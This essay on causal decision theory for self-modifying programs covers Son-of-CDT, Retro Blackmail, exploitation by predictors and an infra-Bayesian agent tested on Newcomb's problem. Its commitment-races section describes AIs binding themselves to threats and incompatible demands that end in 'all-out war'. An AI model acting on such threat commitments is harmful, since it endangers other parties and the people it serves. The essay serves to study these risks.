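Programs may be able to make firmer commitments than people can. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) gives the example of an AI that deploys a subagent bound to instructions others can audit. Such commitments can also refer to one another.

Suppose two programs play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The second program has publicly committed to cooperate if the first makes the same commitment, and to defect otherwise. If the first program makes the commitment, it causes the second to cooperate, and gets 2. If it doesn't, it gets at most 1. CDT therefore recommends the commitment.

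As with the hitchhiker's contract, the commitment helps because it comes before the decision it is meant to influence. If a seller has already made her forecast, having a wide choice of commitments can do harm. A program that can rewrite itself freely is like the human buyer who could sign any of three contracts on Monday. If the seller copied the program on Sunday, CDT recommends on Monday that it rewrite itself to buy whichever box then seems more likely to be full, and the program loses $1. It would have lost nothing if the only rule it could install had been one against buying.

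### What CDT would rewrite itself into

A sufficiently intelligent program might notice this weakness and replace CDT with something better. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that the program would repair only part of the fault.

In one of their examples, a program is about to be copied and will then play the prisoner's dilemma above against its copy. If it remains a causalist, both defect and each gets 1. If it first rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, each gets 2. The rewrite comes before the copying, so it causes both to cooperate, and CDT recommends it.

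In general, CDT recommends that the program rewrite itself as an agent that always acts as the program would have bound it to act at the moment of the rewrite. This successor is called Son-of-CDT. Arbital's *Son of CDT* explains that the moment of its creation still has special importance for its decisions. In Newcomb's problem, it takes one box if the predictor examined the successor itself, but both if she examined the original program and worked out what successor it would write.

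Suppose the program rewrites itself on Monday and makes its choices on Friday. The results against a perfect predictor depend on when she copied the code:

| | She copied it on Sunday | She copied it on Tuesday |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomb's problem | Takes both boxes, gets $1,000 | Takes one box, gets $1,000,000 |
| The seller of $1 boxes | Buys a box, loses $1 | Refuses, loses nothing |

Sunday's copy rewrites itself just as the original does, so it gives the predictor an equally exact forecast of Friday's choice, even if she waits until Thursday to run it. But when CDT evaluates Monday's rewrite, it treats whatever Sunday's copy will do as fixed. A rewrite that made the successor take one box would therefore seem to lose $1,000 and gain nothing. Another rewrite would not help because, as Arbital notes, any further agents that Son-of-CDT creates keep the same dividing date.

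A causalist can say that the program has done everything a rewrite can do, since a rewrite can't affect a copy taken earlier. But the program is still exposed to anyone who has its original code. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a case called Retro Blackmail. A researcher obtains the original code of a program that has grown rich by trading shares. She can release a virus that will cost her and the program $150 million each unless the program pays her $100 million. She will release it only if she is confident that the program will pay. After she gets the code but before she decides, the program can rewrite itself so that it never pays.

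Let p be the program's probability that the researcher's copy would decline this rewrite, which would lead her to release the virus. The program's expected losses are:

- Rewrite itself: p × $150 million
- Stay as it is: p × $100 million

CDT uses the same p in both lines because the program cannot influence the copy, so the rewrite never looks better to CDT. Soares and Fallenstein say that if the program is certain the copy would decline, the program would pay $49 million to avoid having the rewrite forced on it. The copy reasons the same way, so the researcher releases the virus and collects $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein add that the program would decline the rewrite even if it had the chance before she obtained the code. She makes her forecast from the original version, and nothing the running program does can influence how a copy of that version will behave.

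Switching to EDT would expose the program to a different trick. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, the program owns shares in a company and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal there, which would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who has the program's code finds out whether there is a scandal. She then asks the program for $100 million only if there is no scandal and she predicts that it will pay, or there is a scandal and she predicts that it will refuse. Her message explains this rule. An evidentialist program that gets the message pays, because paying is a sure sign that there is no scandal, whereas a causalist program refuses because paying cannot prevent one.

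With a perfect predictor, the evidentialist loses 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million on average. The causalist loses only the $0.6 million it would have lost anyway from the risk of scandal. Publishing one's code is dangerous under either theory, but different people profit in each case.

### Copies made before the rewrite

The order of events also matters when a program meets its own copies. Suppose the program in the prisoner's dilemma missed its chance to rewrite itself before it was copied, but each copy can still rewrite itself afterwards. If a copy assigns probability p to the other cooperating, it calculates an expected payoff of 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting. Neither copy therefore rewrites itself to cooperate, and each gets 1. Soares and Fallenstein think that cooperating would be wise even against an imperfect copy. If the other makes the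 same choice 90% of the time, those who cooperate average 1.8 and those who defect average 1.2. A causalist will object that these averages weight outcomes by their probability given the choice, as evidential decision theory does.

An outsider can profit from the copies' behaviour. Suppose each copy has $2 in an account and knows the password to the other's account. The outsider offers each copy $1 for the other's password. A copy gains $1 by selling, whatever the other does, so both sell. The outsider empties both accounts, and each copy ends up with $1 instead of $2. Unlike in the sale of boxes, a copy could not have protected itself by refusing, because the other might still have sold the password to the refusing copy's account.

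Schwarz's proposal to give causalists different desires works well here. If both copies care about their combined wealth, each sees that selling a password earns the pair $1 but loses them $2, so CDT recommends refusing. A developer who runs many copies could give them all this shared goal. The goal would not protect a single copy from the seller of boxes, since buying a box also looks like a gain for the whole group.

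### Racing to commit

A program that can bind itself early has an advantage only if others have not done so first. Suppose two programs must agree on how to divide $100 and get nothing if they fail. One has irrevocably bound itself to demand $99. When the other learns this, it will accept $1 if it follows CDT, since the alternative is nothing. Each therefore has reason to bind itself first. But if both bind themselves to demand $99 before learning what the other has done, neither gets anything.

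Kokotajlo (2019) calls this situation a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem*. The post concerns agents who choose purely by expected consequences, regardless of how their present options came about. Such agents threaten others when they expect this to work, and give in to credible threats. Which agent counts as first depends on what commitments each knows about when it makes its own, not strictly on clock time. A program that studies its rival's code before committing may discover a commitment it then has to accept, so it has a reason to commit before it has thought carefully.

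Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that bind themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. They use slightly different definitions of a fair bargain, so each regards the other's demands as bullying, and the two end up in all-out war. Giving up CDT would not obviously prevent this, because an agent that never yields to threats still has to decide which demands are threats. Becoming Son-of-CDT does not help much either, since Son-of-CDT still gives in to commitments that the rewrite could not have influenced.

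People disagree about how serious a problem commitment races are. One objection is that ruinous threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans. Kokotajlo answers that an AI could make a lifelong commitment just by altering its code, that others could verify the commitment more easily, and that some AIs might have little to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. Another objection is that any AI foolish enough to commit in haste would be too foolish to do much harm. Kokotajlo hopes so but would not count on it, and is not certain that commitment races are a big problem.

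In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligence could resist this kind of pressure by not simulating the other party until it had made its own commitment. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author now claims only that if both sides have already made demands that overlap a little, such as $52 and $50 out of $100, the proposed method could keep the overlap from turning into a disaster. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that the commitments that could help AIs cooperate might also let them lock in incompatible demands.

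### A program built to expect a predictor

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built a program that takes predictors into account from the start, described in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). When it has no basis for precise probabilities, it assumes the worst, much like the cautious buyer who refused the seller's boxes.

They tested the program on a small version of Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The program chooses a probability p of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy a reads this policy and forecasts one box with probability (2a − 1) × p + (1 − a). The average winnings in dollars are then:

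- 10 × [(2a − 1) × p + (1 − a)] + (1 − p)

Raising p increases this amount if 10 × (2a − 1) exceeds 1, that is, if the accuracy a is above 55%. At 90% accuracy, always taking one box earns $9 on average, and always taking both earns $2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the program took one box when the accuracy was above 55% and both boxes when it was below, and earned the best possible average each time.

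Aryal and colleagues' simulation is limited evidence against CDT. They gave the program the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. They argue that a causalist would take both boxes, but they don't report running a causalist program. The program also picks a policy before the predictor reads it, so the choice of policy influences the forecast. A causalist choosing a policy at that point would also take one box. A harder test would use a predictor that could read only an earlier version of the program.

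Their other experiments show that assuming the worst can lower a program's score. In one, the program chooses repeatedly between two arms of a gambling machine. In risky worlds, the arm that gives rewards more often also sometimes deducts 1,000 points. When 99% of worlds were risky, a standard program that started with an estimate of 1% had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for the cautious program. But when only 1% of worlds were risky, the cautious program typically scored 39.6 points below the best policy, while a standard program with an accurate estimate scored 0.4 below.

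Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues about programs that learn from experience how valuable each act is. When rewards depend on a program's policy, such programs can settle only on ratifiable policies, and may never reach the best one. In Newcomb's problem, settling on a ratifiable policy would mean learning to take both boxes.

### How rare such cases are

A causalist can accept all this and reply that it hardly matters. Neal's predictor would have to deceive many people to collect her data, and he thinks practical, ethical and financial obstacles make it unlikely that anyone will ever carry out the scheme. An agent who would take both boxes loses nothing if nobody ever sets the problem. A powerful program can also keep such problems rare by guarding its code and avoiding strangers, and it may need so much computing power that few people could afford to run a copy.

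This is a reasonable answer to Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor gives money away. It is weaker against the seller of boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that someone who can take money from causalists has an incentive to create the opportunity. Suppose running the program once costs the seller $1,000. She can offer a prize of $2,300 and charge $1,100 for a box. The program values one of the boxes at $1,150 or more, so it buys, and she makes $100. She can then make the same offer to every other copy in the same state and surroundings without running the program again, and make $1,100 each time. If a full run costs too much, a cheaper method that predicts only slightly better than chance still lets her profit.

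A causalist program also cannot just refuse to trade. CDT recommends buying a box once the boxes are in front of it, so the program would have to adopt a rule against such purchases before the seller copies its code. A rule against trading with anyone who has the code would also exclude friendly sellers. The program gains $2 from a friendly seller who always puts $3 in the box she expects it to buy, and loses $1 to the hostile seller. The rule therefore leaves the program better off only if hostile sellers are more than twice as common as friendly ones.

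Some people who have the code do not need the program's agreement. The researcher in Retro Blackmail can release her virus whether or not the program wants to deal with her. This is not exploitation in the sense used for the boxes, because refusing her demand costs $150 million. But the program's wealth makes it a more attractive target, and a developer who publishes the original code gives everyone the means to attempt similar blackmail.
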